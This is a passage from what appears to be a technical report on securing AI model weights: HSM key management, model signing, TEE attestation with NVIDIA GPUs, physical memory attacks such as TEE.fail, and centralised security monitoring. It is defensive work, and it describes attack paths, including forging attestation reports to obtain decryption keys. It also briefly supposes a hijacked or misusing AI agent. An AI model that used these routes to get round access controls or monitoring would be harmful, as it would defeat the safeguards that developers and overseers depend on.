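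Login delays and key type can also slow a restart. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* reports that logins to AWS's newer CloudHSM devices became much slower when many clients connected at once, until AWS fixed the firmware in December 2025. *Unexpectedly low performance of unwrapping RSA keys on CloudHSM* describes a customer who managed only about 2.5 operations per second per HSM because he was unwrapping large RSA private keys. At that rate, one HSM would take 27 minutes to unwrap 4,096 keys. Operators should test a full restart with the keys they actually use.

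Quotas also make it possible to stop a training run without attacking it. AWS counts all requests from one account in a region together, including those its storage service makes on the customer's behalf. A faulty experiment or a hijacked agent could use up the quota and keep run-42 from reading its checkpoint. AWS counts each request against the quota of the account that makes it, so putting experiments in a separate account prevents this.

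### From creation to destruction

The HSM should generate the root key itself, because nobody can tell from a key whether its maker used good random numbers or kept a copy. The certificate for the Go library disclaims any assurance about keys from outside the module, and the same caution applies to HSMs. Organisations usually create a root key in a formal ceremony, in which several custodians follow a written script in front of witnesses.

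Operators need to back up the root key on the day they create it. If the only HSM holding the key fails, every checkpoint becomes permanently unreadable. The operator can copy the key, encrypted, to a second HSM at another site. AWS supports transfers between CloudHSM and most commercial HSMs by wrapping the key with RSA, but only for keys that the customer has marked as exportable. An attacker with enough permissions could also export such a key. The HSM should therefore require several people to approve an export, and should encrypt the exported key only with the backup device's public key.

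That last rule is quorum control, in which, for example, three of five custodians must approve an operation. A backup can follow a similar rule through a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The HSM treats the key s as a number and chooses a random curve of the form

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Each custodian receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two points reveal nothing about it.

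Requiring three of five custodians balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one custodian, the chance of compromising at least three is about 0.12%. If each custodian is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three are available in 99.1% of cases. Both figures assume that custodians fail independently. Five people who work for the same manager, or keep their cards in the same safe, give much less protection. Quorum control is too slow for daily work, because a job that restarts at night can't wait for three people. It suits rare operations, such as exporting or deleting keys, changing access policies and updating the HSM's firmware.

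Rotation means replacing a key before anyone is known to have stolen it. With envelope encryption, the operator can replace a project's key-encryption key without re-encrypting the data. If each of run-42's 720 checkpoints has 4,096 shards, the KMS has to rewrap 2.9 million data keys, which takes five minutes at 10,000 per second. Re-encrypting the 10 petabytes of checkpoints would take 28 hours at 100 gigabytes per second. But rewrapping doesn't help against a thief who has already copied the data keys. In that case, the operator must re-encrypt the shards with new data keys, and the thief can still decrypt any copies made before then.

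Destroying a key is the most practical way to delete data that exists in many places. Once the operator destroys the key for an old checkpoint, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. This requires a separate key for each checkpoint, and it fails if a copy of the key survives in a cache or an HSM backup. Deleting keys is also an attractive way to sabotage an operator. AWS therefore makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a KMS key, and an operator should treat every request to delete an important model's key as a possible attack.

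### Where to put the HSM

| Option | Who controls the root key | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network HSM | The operator | Complete control over the device and its policies | The operator has to handle capacity, backups and failures |
| Cloud KMS | The provider's HSMs, under the customer's policy | High capacity, with logs and access rules built in | The provider's software decides who may use the key |
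| Chip in each server | A central service, which supplies working keys to the chips | Local speed, and capacity that grows with the cluster | Few types of machine support it so far |
| Customer's keys outside the cloud | The customer | The customer can cut off the provider | A slow or broken connection can stop the job |

When a customer rents a network HSM through CloudHSM, AWS monitors the health of the devices and the customer controls the keys. An AI developer that owns its data centres can run HSMs without an outside provider, which is probably the best choice for the root keys of its most valuable models. For other keys, a cloud KMS is easier to run well, which matters because a badly configured HSM is no safer than a well-run KMS.

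Microsoft has begun to put an HSM chip in each new Azure server. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* argues that central HSMs create bottlenecks and that one compromised service can affect every customer who depends on it. A local chip avoids the trip across the network and keeps the working key out of main memory. Microsoft has also published the chip's firmware and an independent audit report.

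Today's product is of little use for training clusters. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview*, customers can use it only on certain general-purpose AMD machines running Windows, while AI training generally runs on Linux and GPUs. It doesn't support confidential virtual machines, so customers can't yet combine it with a trusted execution environment. It also loses its keys at every reboot, so after a mass restart every machine would still have to contact the central service. But each would need only one key-encryption key, which the chip could use to unwrap the data keys locally. This would be as fast as using an intermediate key, but wouldn't leave that key in 10,000 servers' memory. The data keys would still have to enter main memory unless the chip were fast enough to decrypt the shards too, and the overview gives no speeds.

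In October 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced a service that lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud. The service is part of what CoreWeave calls its Zero Trust AI Framework, and works with a customer's own HSM, key-management software or another cloud's KMS. CoreWeave's storage derives a working key from the customer's key source, and the customer sets how long the working key remains valid. If the customer withdraws access, the next derivation fails. CoreWeave says that the customer's own key never reaches its systems. The service was due for limited availability in the last quarter of 2026. Customers could already use an older method, in which they give the storage system an encryption key to use.

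AWS and Google already support external keys, and Thales' *Microsoft Azure Key Vault Managed HSM* describes how a customer's own HSM can encrypt a key that Azure manages. All of these arrangements make the cloud depend on the customer's equipment and network. Google requires an answer within 150 milliseconds, as Thales' *Google EKM Performance Summary* notes, so a customer with one HSM on another continent may struggle to meet that limit.

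CoreWeave's framework covers six areas in all:

- customer control of the keys for stored data
- customer approval for access by CoreWeave's support staff
- attestation of servers, which can be a condition for releasing keys
- encryption of weights and data in use
- a commitment not to train models on customers' data
- encryption of CoreWeave's backbone network

The framework only partly "replaces assurances with architecture", as an executive said it does. The commitment on training is an assurance, and the protection of data in use was still a plan, which CoreWeave intended to begin on selected bare-metal machines. Without that protection, controlling the keys no longer protects the weights once a server has decrypted them. A customer who withdraws a key can stop CoreWeave's systems from opening the stored files again, perhaps after a delay, but the weights stay readable on every machine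 that has already loaded them.

### Signing models, containers and firmware

Encryption controls who can read a model, and a signature shows who released it. The two need different keys because every serving machine must have a data key to load the weights. An attacker who takes over one of these machines could use that key to encrypt an altered shard with a valid AES-GCM tag. The attacker couldn't produce a valid signature, because the signing key stays in an HSM that serving machines can't reach.

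A developer can sign a model in four steps:

1. Each machine calculates a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, of the shards it has written.
2. The release software lists the 4,096 fingerprints in a manifest, together with the model's name and version.
3. After the required approvals, the HSM signs a 32-byte fingerprint of the manifest.
4. Before a server loads the model, it recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

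If one processor core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, it needs a quarter of a second to hash a shard and 17 minutes to hash the whole model. Splitting the work between machines makes the check fast enough to run every time a model loads.

Containers work the same way. The build system signs each image's fingerprint, and the cluster's admission policy rejects images without a valid signature. For firmware, the manufacturer signs each version and a chip on the machine checks the signature at start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which the chip also stores a minimum version number and refuses anything older. Model servers need similar protection, since an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature. Microsoft and others are developing Caliptra, the component that anchors these firmware checks in a chip. Its design is open source, so outsiders can examine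 how it works.

A signature shows only which key signed a file. An HSM will sign a model trained on poisoned data just as it would a clean one. Developers should also keep separate keys for test and production releases. Otherwise an experimental model, or a container with its security checks switched off, will pass verification on production machines.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of the US State and Commerce departments, among others. The US government linked the group to China. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens on its own computers. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that the group had accessed the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors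 at Microsoft.

Several of those errors concerned key management. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual rotation caused an outage. Its software also accepted business-account tokens signed with the consumer key. Microsoft's monitoring did not detect the forged tokens, and the State Department discovered the intrusion from its logs. The board could not establish how the group got the key. Microsoft first suggested that it had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory, but later said it had never found a dump containing the key.

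An HSM that had generated the key and never allowed its export would probably have prevented the theft. Storm-0558 would then have needed access to Microsoft's signing service for every forged token, which would have left records and given Microsoft a way to shut the group out. The HSM would not have replaced the old key or corrected the faulty check on business accounts. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had moved its token-signing keys into HSMs and automated their rotation.

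An AI cluster has a similar key, which its identity service uses to sign workload certificates. Whoever steals it can issue a certificate in run-42's name. The KMS will then unwrap run-42's checkpoint keys for the thief, even though the root key has never left its HSM. The identity key therefore needs at least as much protection as the root key, and HSMs are fast enough to provide it. AWS lists about 3,000 elliptic-curve signatures per second for a cluster of two newer CloudHSM devices. At that rate, all 10,000 machines can get new certificates in just over three seconds.

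### Theft without stealing the key

An HSM mainly protects the key, though vendors often say it protects the model. Microsoft says its server chip offers "oracle-style key usage to authorized services". In cryptography, an oracle is a component that answers requests without revealing its secret. An attacker who takes over an authorised service can therefore get the same answers the service did.

If the attacker controls run-42, he can ask the KMS to unwrap the 4,096 data keys and have them in four seconds. A tight policy restricts him to run-42's own checkpoints. A limit on requests helps against someone who tries to unlock every model in the company, but it must be high enough for run-42 to get the keys it needs at a restart. An alert for unwrapping outside a restart is more useful, because a training job rarely needs old keys during normal running. Releasing keys only to machines that pass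 attestation, as NVIDIA's reference design does, also reduces the number of machines he can request them from.

The data keys together take up only 131 kilobytes, too little for outbound limits to stop their theft. A thief who has already copied the encrypted shards from a poorly guarded backup needs only these keys to decrypt them. Operators should therefore apply outbound limits to encrypted copies as well as readable ones.

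The HSM protects only stored copies of the weights. A thief can copy decrypted weights from a machine's memory without making a request to the HSM, so the HSM's log will show nothing unusual.

### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure most key exchanges and signatures today. No known quantum attack would break AES with 256-bit keys. The root, project and data keys in the example are all AES keys, so the developer doesn't have to re-encrypt its checkpoints. It still has to replace the RSA wrapping that moves keys between HSMs, the key exchange in TLS connections, and the algorithms that sign models, firmware and certificates. NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

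An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Biometric Update's *Thales launches Luna 8* gives this strategy, called "harvest now, decrypt later", as a reason to start migrating early. The threat is less serious for model weights, because a model from 2026 will probably have little value in 2036. Customers' prompts may contain medical or legal secrets that matter for decades, so the connections that carry them should switch to post-quantum encryption first. Firmware signatures are also urgent, because manufacturers often build the verification key permanently into a chip, and a server bought today without post-quantum verification may never get it.

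Biometric Update's *Versasec adds post-quantum and biometric key support* reports that NIST plans to deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. The US government's most sensitive systems must move earlier, adopting post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to a vendor announcement in Live Trading News' *KXCO Upgrades Its Post-Quantum Stack*.

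Few validated products are available so far. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) searched 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 and found only 23 that covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, six of which were for HSMs. Validation also takes a long time. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added both algorithms in April 2025 but didn't receive its certificate until November 2026, 19 months later.

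Certifying the library doesn't update the products that contain it. Hurst points out that manufacturers sometimes build OpenSSL directly into their programs, so updating the server's copy doesn't update those programs. An AI cluster has many such components, from storage software to network switches, and the operator has to ask each supplier when it will update its version.

Support for post-quantum algorithms varies across HSM products and services. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* credits Thales with the first validated HSM to include all the post-quantum algorithms in the US National Security Agency's suite. Crypto4A (2026), a Canadian manufacturer, claims the first Level 3 validation for an HSM with all the post-quantum algorithms that NIST has approved. Both claims can be true because the NSA and NIST lists differ. No post-quantum algorithms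 are listed for Microsoft's server chip, while AWS KMS offers ML-DSA signing at up to 1,000 operations per second.

The new signatures are larger. A common version of ML-DSA produces a 3,309-byte signature, compared with 64 bytes for the usual elliptic-curve signature. The extra size doesn't matter for a 2-terabyte model with one signature, but it adds up for the short-lived certificates that thousands of machines exchange whenever they connect.

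## Releasing model keys only to verified machines

An HSM can't protect weights once a server has decrypted them, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the server's operating system and administrators from accessing them. The key service therefore sends the data key only to servers that have proved by attestation that they are running an approved TEE.

A developer that rents servers and releases its model keys only to verified machines no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators, but it depends on the companies that designed the processor and the GPU. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that with a trusted execution environment, one company can run the chip, another can secure it and a third can control the data.

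### From power-on to readable weights

Suppose a server has to load its share of the 1-terabyte model from the earlier examples. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a TEE obtains a key, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain how NVIDIA's H100 GPU takes part. With an HSM-backed key service added, the steps are:

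1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine (VM). It encrypts the VM's memory with a key that it creates for that VM alone, and takes a fingerprint of the software that the VM starts with.
2. Each GPU boots. Code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, so the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the VM, agree on a shared secret. They derive from it the keys that will encrypt the traffic between them.
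4. The VM collects evidence. Each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys, and the processor signs a report containing the fingerprint of the VM's software and the temporary public key.
5. The VM sends all the reports to a verifier. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that nobody has revoked the certificates. It also compares the 64 records in each GPU's report with the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes.
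6. A key broker compares the results with the developer's policy. The policy might accept only the current version of the model-loading program, on recent firmware, with debugging switched off.
7. If everything matches, the HSM unwraps the data key. The key service encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it to the VM. Only the VM has the private key, so nobody else can use the reply.
8. The VM downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them into protected memory of their own.

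The reports must also include a random number that the verifier has just chosen. Otherwise an attacker could record a good report and reuse it later.

### What each signature proves

| Signature | What it proves | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's report | The VM started with this software on a genuine processor | Intel or AMD |
| GPU's identity certificate | The chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with its own unique key | NVIDIA's factory and certificate authority |
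| GPU's report | The GPU is running this firmware with these settings | NVIDIA's chip design and boot code |
| NVIDIA's list of correct values | NVIDIA released this firmware | NVIDIA's release process |
| Signature on the loading program | The developer released this program | The developer's build system and approvers |

None of these signatures protects the broker's policy, and anyone who can edit the policy can get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds a rule that lets their own account use the key, and decrypts the weights outside a TEE. Changes to the policy therefore need quorum approval, like changes to an HSM.

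Outdated entries in the policy are dangerous too. If the developer retires a loading program because of a security flaw but leaves its fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program in a genuine TEE, exploit the flaw and read the key. A policy that releases keys to a TEE in debug mode also effectively exposes them to everyone on that server, because debug mode lets an outsider inspect a running TEE.

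### Where to keep the key service

A developer can keep the key service in three places. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own KMS, which may already support attestation, but the provider has physical and network access to it. If the developer uses a TEE because it doesn't trust the provider, keeping the key there defeats the purpose.

The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, with its own HSMs. This takes the key away from the provider, but the developer has to write code that validates attestation reports, and a bug in that code could release the key to a fake TEE. The service also has to be reachable from the provider's network.

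The last option is to generate and keep the key inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. Many TEEs have no private storage that survives a restart, so a power cut that stops every copy of the key service could make the weights permanently unreadable. Backing up the key in an HSM prevents this but puts a copy outside the TEE.

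Wherever the key service runs, the developer can keep it offline and connect it only when a server needs to load the model. This is practical for a dangerous model that a few researchers load once a week, but much less so for a large deployment. If each of the example fleet's thousand accelerator groups restarts once every 90 days, the developer has to connect the key service about 11 times a day, at unpredictable hours.

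### NVIDIA's hardware, from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA first sold confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, and a hardware firewall stops the server from reading it. The weights in this region are not encrypted. They are protected from physical probing mainly because the memory sits inside the same package as the GPU, and cutting the package open may well destroy it.

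The GPU can't read the VM's encrypted memory either, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can access. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it. An H100 uses 44 separate keys for the various kinds of traffic.

NVIDIA has published little about how this works. In a study first released in July 2025, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the design by intercepting the driver's communication with one H100 and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. They also tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the control area through which a server normally manages the GPU. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations returned values, and no public document explains what most of them are for. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to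 explain why these locations need to stay visible.

The team found several weaknesses in the traffic:

- Commands to the GPU are encrypted, but their headers are not. An administrator of the server can follow the commands' progress, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop them.
- The GPU's signal that it has finished erasing memory has no protection, so an attacker could tamper with it.
- Large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, which may reveal their size.

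None of this exposed weights or prompts. But Gu and colleagues could not examine the path that carries most of them, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They marked its security as unknown and could only reason about how it ought to work. Their study gives some confidence in the design but does not confirm that the weights are safe. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

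Hopper's larger security gap is in the links between GPUs. At first, a confidential VM could use only one GPU. Later software allows several but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted to save time. The example model needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so its servers would send a lot of data over unprotected links. When a model is serving users, each GPU usually keeps its own share of the weights and the links carry intermediate results, so an eavesdropper would mostly threaten users' privacy. In training methods that send the model from machine to machine, the weights themselves cross the links.

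Blackwell, the next generation, was due to add NVLink encryption and trusted I/O, which lets a GPU read a confidential VM's memory over an encrypted connection without a staging buffer. The chips shipped before the software was ready. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux received its first support for trusted I/O only in February 2026.

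Blackwell's flagship racks pair the GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor, and NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. The GPU's protection depends on a confidential VM on the processor, so a developer who wants the full sequence on Blackwell apparently needs servers with Intel or AMD processors.

NVIDIA designed its Rubin generation to remove these limits. Its Vera processor supports confidential computing, and VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first platform to extend it across processors, GPUs and NVLink in a whole rack. NVIDIA now says the platform's chips are in full production. The security claims still come from the manufacturer, and Gu and colleagues tested only the H100.

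Cloud services may also take time to offer the new protection. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure. However, a provider on the list may only intend to offer it. CoreWeave's protection of data in use, for example, was still only planned in October 2026.

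Attesting a whole rack is harder than attesting one GPU. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) presented this as an open challenge, since dozens of GPUs, processors and switches have to pass as one trusted system. An NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 processors. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing the check, perhaps because it missed a firmware update, about 10% of racks will contain at least one failure. Withholding the keys from such a rack leaves millions of dollars' worth of hardware idle, while releasing them sends weights to an unverified chip.

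### Other accelerators

Much less is known about confidential computing on the chips of NVIDIA's rivals. Google has extended it to its TPUs, and Apple runs private inference on its own chips, but neither has published much about how the hardware works. AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, protects VMs on its server processors but does not by itself protect its AI accelerators. Researchers have also built prototypes for other types of accelerator, whose hardware they can often change more freely than a GPU's.

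An operator can partly protect an accelerator that has no TEE by letting only one confidential VM use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method isn't completely secure. The weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and the operator still has to switch off the accelerator's debugging features. A developer that uses several brands of chip may therefore need a separate key policy for each, and a thief can target the weakest one.

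### Confidential Containers

Most AI clusters run containers, and few operators want to build confidential VMs by hand. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to automate the work with Confidential Containers, an open-source project for Kubernetes. Kubernetes schedules containers in small groups called pods. Confidential Containers puts each pod in its own lightweight confidential VM, with direct access to a confidential GPU if it needs one. The VM downloads and unpacks the container image itself, so the host never has a readable copy. A program inside the VM then gathers the attestation evidence and requests the model's key from a key broker.

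Unlike an ordinary VM, a confidential VM also protects the tenant from the host, and the model's owner usually doesn't have to rewrite the application to use one.

NVIDIA also lists the design's limits. The operator can still refuse to start a pod or shut it down. Traffic between pods needs its own encryption, such as mutual TLS, and stored data needs separate protection. The design doesn't fix flaws in the application. It makes monitoring harder because security software on the host can't inspect the inside of the VM. A probe like the one in AEGIS would have to run inside the VM and become part of the approved software.

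Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Tinfoil that distributes a model's weights as an encrypted container image. The model's owner releases the decryption key after checking the TEE, and the user checks the same TEE before sending a prompt. Red Hat presented the project as exploratory work, not as a supported product.

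### Protecting users' data and protecting the model

These two checks serve different people. Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) treat the confidentiality of users' data and of the model as separate goals, and a system can achieve either without the other.

To protect users' data, the customer's program has to verify the TEE and encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Many services instead decrypt prompts at a gateway before passing them on, so the gateway's operator can read every prompt even if the next server is a TEE.

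The model's owner has to verify the trusted execution environment (TEE) before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. This stops a cloud provider from copying the weights, but it gives users no privacy from the model's owner, because the owner approves the software and could approve a version that records every prompt.

The paper's threat model assumes that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, including the programs that start the TEE. The model's owner, the user and the provider also treat one another as attackers, and none should be able to read what belongs to another.

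Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the loading program should contain no secrets, because the provider can read its code before it starts. It should work with many models, so that it rarely has to change and all the parties can audit it. It should communicate with the outside only through one narrow channel and a short list of permitted services. The paper also distinguishes flaws in the chips and the vendor's software, which the developer can patch only when a fix arrives, from the developer's own mistakes, such as a careless key policy. For SL5, it repeats RAND's recommendation that developers employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components they buy.

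The paper covers only the serving of finished models. If run-42 trains outside a TEE, its weights are readable on thousands of machines before the developer encrypts them for deployment. The developer can harden those machines and delete the unencrypted copies afterwards, or train inside TEEs. Hopper's unencrypted links and the unfinished software for Blackwell are currently obstacles to training inside TEEs.

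### Private inference services

Apple, Google and Meta all run services whose main purpose is to protect users' data. They differ in how much an outsider could check as of late 2025:

| Service | Where it runs | What outsiders can examine | What they can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Source code for some security-critical parts, and a research environment for testing the software | That the published code matches all the software in use; how the chips provide the protection |
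| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs | A summary of an audit by the security firm NCC Group | Most of the software, since Google has not published the service's source code |
| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Confidential VMs | Two detailed audit reports | That the reviewed code matches all the software in use |

Apple lets outsiders test the most for themselves, while Meta's audits show most clearly what can go wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits found that Meta's attestation reports did not include a fresh random number from the user. An attacker who physically extracted a key from one server could have used it with an old report to impersonate Meta's service. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits also rated the inability to match code to running software as high severity, because changing one instruction could add a back door.

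These services also try to hide who is asking. One common method, Oblivious HTTP, sends requests through a relay run by another company. The relay can read the user's network address but not the prompt, and the AI service can read the prompt but not the address. This works only if the two companies don't cooperate. Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could have given each WhatsApp user a different encryption key and used the keys to identify users.

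Hiding the user's identity also makes it difficult to steer a particular person's prompts to a compromised server. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers, each prompt has a 0.1% chance of reaching it, but someone who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of exposing at least one. Hiding identities does not protect the model weights, because the attacker needs only one server with a complete copy.

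Private inference also conflicts with monitoring for abuse. OpenAI has described long-term plans for encryption that would keep chats private even from OpenAI, and for automated systems that could pass serious cases to a small team of reviewers. If the TEE can send a conversation to a reviewer, users have to trust the rules for when it does so, and outsiders need a way to check those rules.

### Physical attacks on memory

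In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat the processor's memory encryption with cheap equipment. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

One kind of interposer only reads memory traffic. To save time, the processors use encryption that always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. According to Intel, if a location holds only a few possible values, an attacker can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. By watching memory while the processor signs something, the attacker may then be able to recover the signing key.

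A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University first did this on older servers, calling the attack WireTap, and then extended it to current DDR5 memory. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents the newer attack as a threat to TEEs meant to protect entire VMs and GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The team extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports.

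The other kind of interposer interferes with the processor's memory requests. In Battering RAM, an attack on older DDR4 memory, it redirects them so that one address leads to data stored at another. The attacker can then read and write memory that Intel's SGX technology should protect. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with British colleagues, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

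For a developer that releases keys by attestation, a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one server. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team forged an Intel report with nonsensical fingerprints that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and forge a report that matches the developer's policy. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will send him the data key even though he has never entered the developer's building. He also needs the encrypted weights, but developers often store those with less protection.

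The attack extends to NVIDIA's GPUs, even though the interposer can't reach their memory. The broker trusts the GPU partly because its driver runs inside a confidential VM. An attacker who forges the processor report can run the driver on an ordinary machine and read everything that passes through it. TEE.fail demonstrates this by using the stolen keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

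The processor makers reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD says the same and plans no fix. According to the forum post, Intel can't repair its memory encryption by updating the processor's built-in code. SecurityWeek said both companies seemed unconcerned about Battering RAM because the attacker needs physical access.

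This answer is reasonable for a developer that owns its data centre and guards it well. The TEE still protects the weights from remote attackers and most administrators, who are the more likely thieves. The answer is much weaker for a developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre, because the provider's staff have physical access and are among the people the TEE is supposed to exclude. An article on Wombatech (2025) criticises companies of all sizes for "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" about what TEEs can do.

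Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's SL4 as calling for a TEE that protects against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude the physical attacks published in 2025 from their threat models, so a developer can't claim SL4 just by buying their processors. It has to supply the physical protection itself.

The developer can record the identity of each processor and GPU at delivery and release keys only to those chips. An attestation key extracted from a server bought elsewhere is then useless, so a thief has to open one of the developer's own machines. Installing an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so staff should inspect any server that loses power without a maintenance order before the broker sends it another key. The broker can also require the server's workload certificate and a connection from the right network, not just the attestation report.

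### Dependence on the chip makers

Even without a physical attack, attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip makers' keys. Someone who steals NVIDIA's certificate keys, or forces NVIDIA to use them, could create an identity for a GPU that doesn't exist.

A forged identity for either the processor or the GPU can be enough to steal the weights, so buying the two from different companies helps less than it may seem. A thief who forges the processor's report can attach a genuine GPU and read the weights on the processor's side. A thief who forges a GPU's identity can attach a fake GPU to a genuine confidential VM, which will send it the weights. A list of the developer's own chips also helps, since the forged identity won't be on it, but it doesn't protect against a back door in the chips or malicious firmware signed by the manufacturer. The developer can reduce but not remove that risk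 by choosing chips whose security components outsiders can study, such as those built around Caliptra.

Key release also depends on the makers' online services. In the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still valid. If the broker requires a fresh result, an outage at NVIDIA can stop a serving fleet from restarting. If it accepts results from the previous day, it may send a key to a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has just revoked. For a valuable model, a day-old result is probably acceptable when the GPU is on the developer's own list and its server has not been opened.

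### Approved code that leaks

An attacker who can take over the program inside a TEE doesn't have to break the TEE itself. A confidential VM running a version of vLLM from before April 2025, with the vulnerable component switched on, would pass attestation if that version was on the approved list. Anyone who could reach the component could then run code inside the VM, where the weights are unencrypted.

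The usual way to remove many potential flaws from a TEE is to keep its software small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs. But a model server still needs a GPU driver, mathematical libraries and the program that handles requests, which together contain millions of lines of code. Outbound limits therefore remain necessary, and the network can enforce them by counting the bytes that leave the TEE, even though it can't read the encrypted traffic.

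A more basic problem is that a fingerprint identifies a program without showing what it does. The provider and the users need to read the source code and have evidence that the running program was built from it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model owner who built the program alone added a line that saves users' prompts. The owner needs the same evidence if the provider builds the program, since the provider could add a line that copies the weights.

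With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, so each party can build the program and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report. Every stage has to be reproducible, including building the container image and the final package for the TEE. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or rely on an independent organisation to build it. The compiler and other build tools also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that the build process for some SGX programs downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

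Attestation also describes the software only as it was at startup. If an attacker takes over a model server a week later, the original report remains valid and the weights are already in memory. Regularly restarting each server from a clean image removes an intruder who has changed only the running program, and forces the server to pass attestation again. With weekly restarts, such an intruder who arrives at a random time has an average of three and a half days before removal. At 10 megabits per second, that is enough time to send out about 380 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the compressed example model.

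## Monitoring the clusters from one security operations centre

Logs may be the only evidence of an intruder who takes over a server after it has passed attestation, or of an employee or AI agent who misuses legitimate access. The security operations centre (SOC) needs logs from the whole facility to find them.

### Why access decisions need central monitoring

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), a draft practice guide, calls for reassessing risk continuously after access begins, which requires fresh evidence. If security software detects malware on a laptop at 10:00 and the decision point receives the warning at 16:00, the attacker has six more hours of approved access.

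The decision point also needs a record of each user's recent requests. According to SecurityWeek, a system that assesses each request on its own is fast but may miss an attacker who stays within a user's permitted role. Considering recent requests as well makes the system more likely to detect stolen credentials.

Even a decision point that keeps a history of past requests covers only the requests it receives. In a theft of weights, the identity service records the login, the key management service (KMS) records the key request, and the network cards record the transfer. Each event has an innocent explanation, which the team running that system will usually accept. OpenAI has acknowledged a failure of this kind before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. One team saw early signs in May, but their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders handling a related incident in July.

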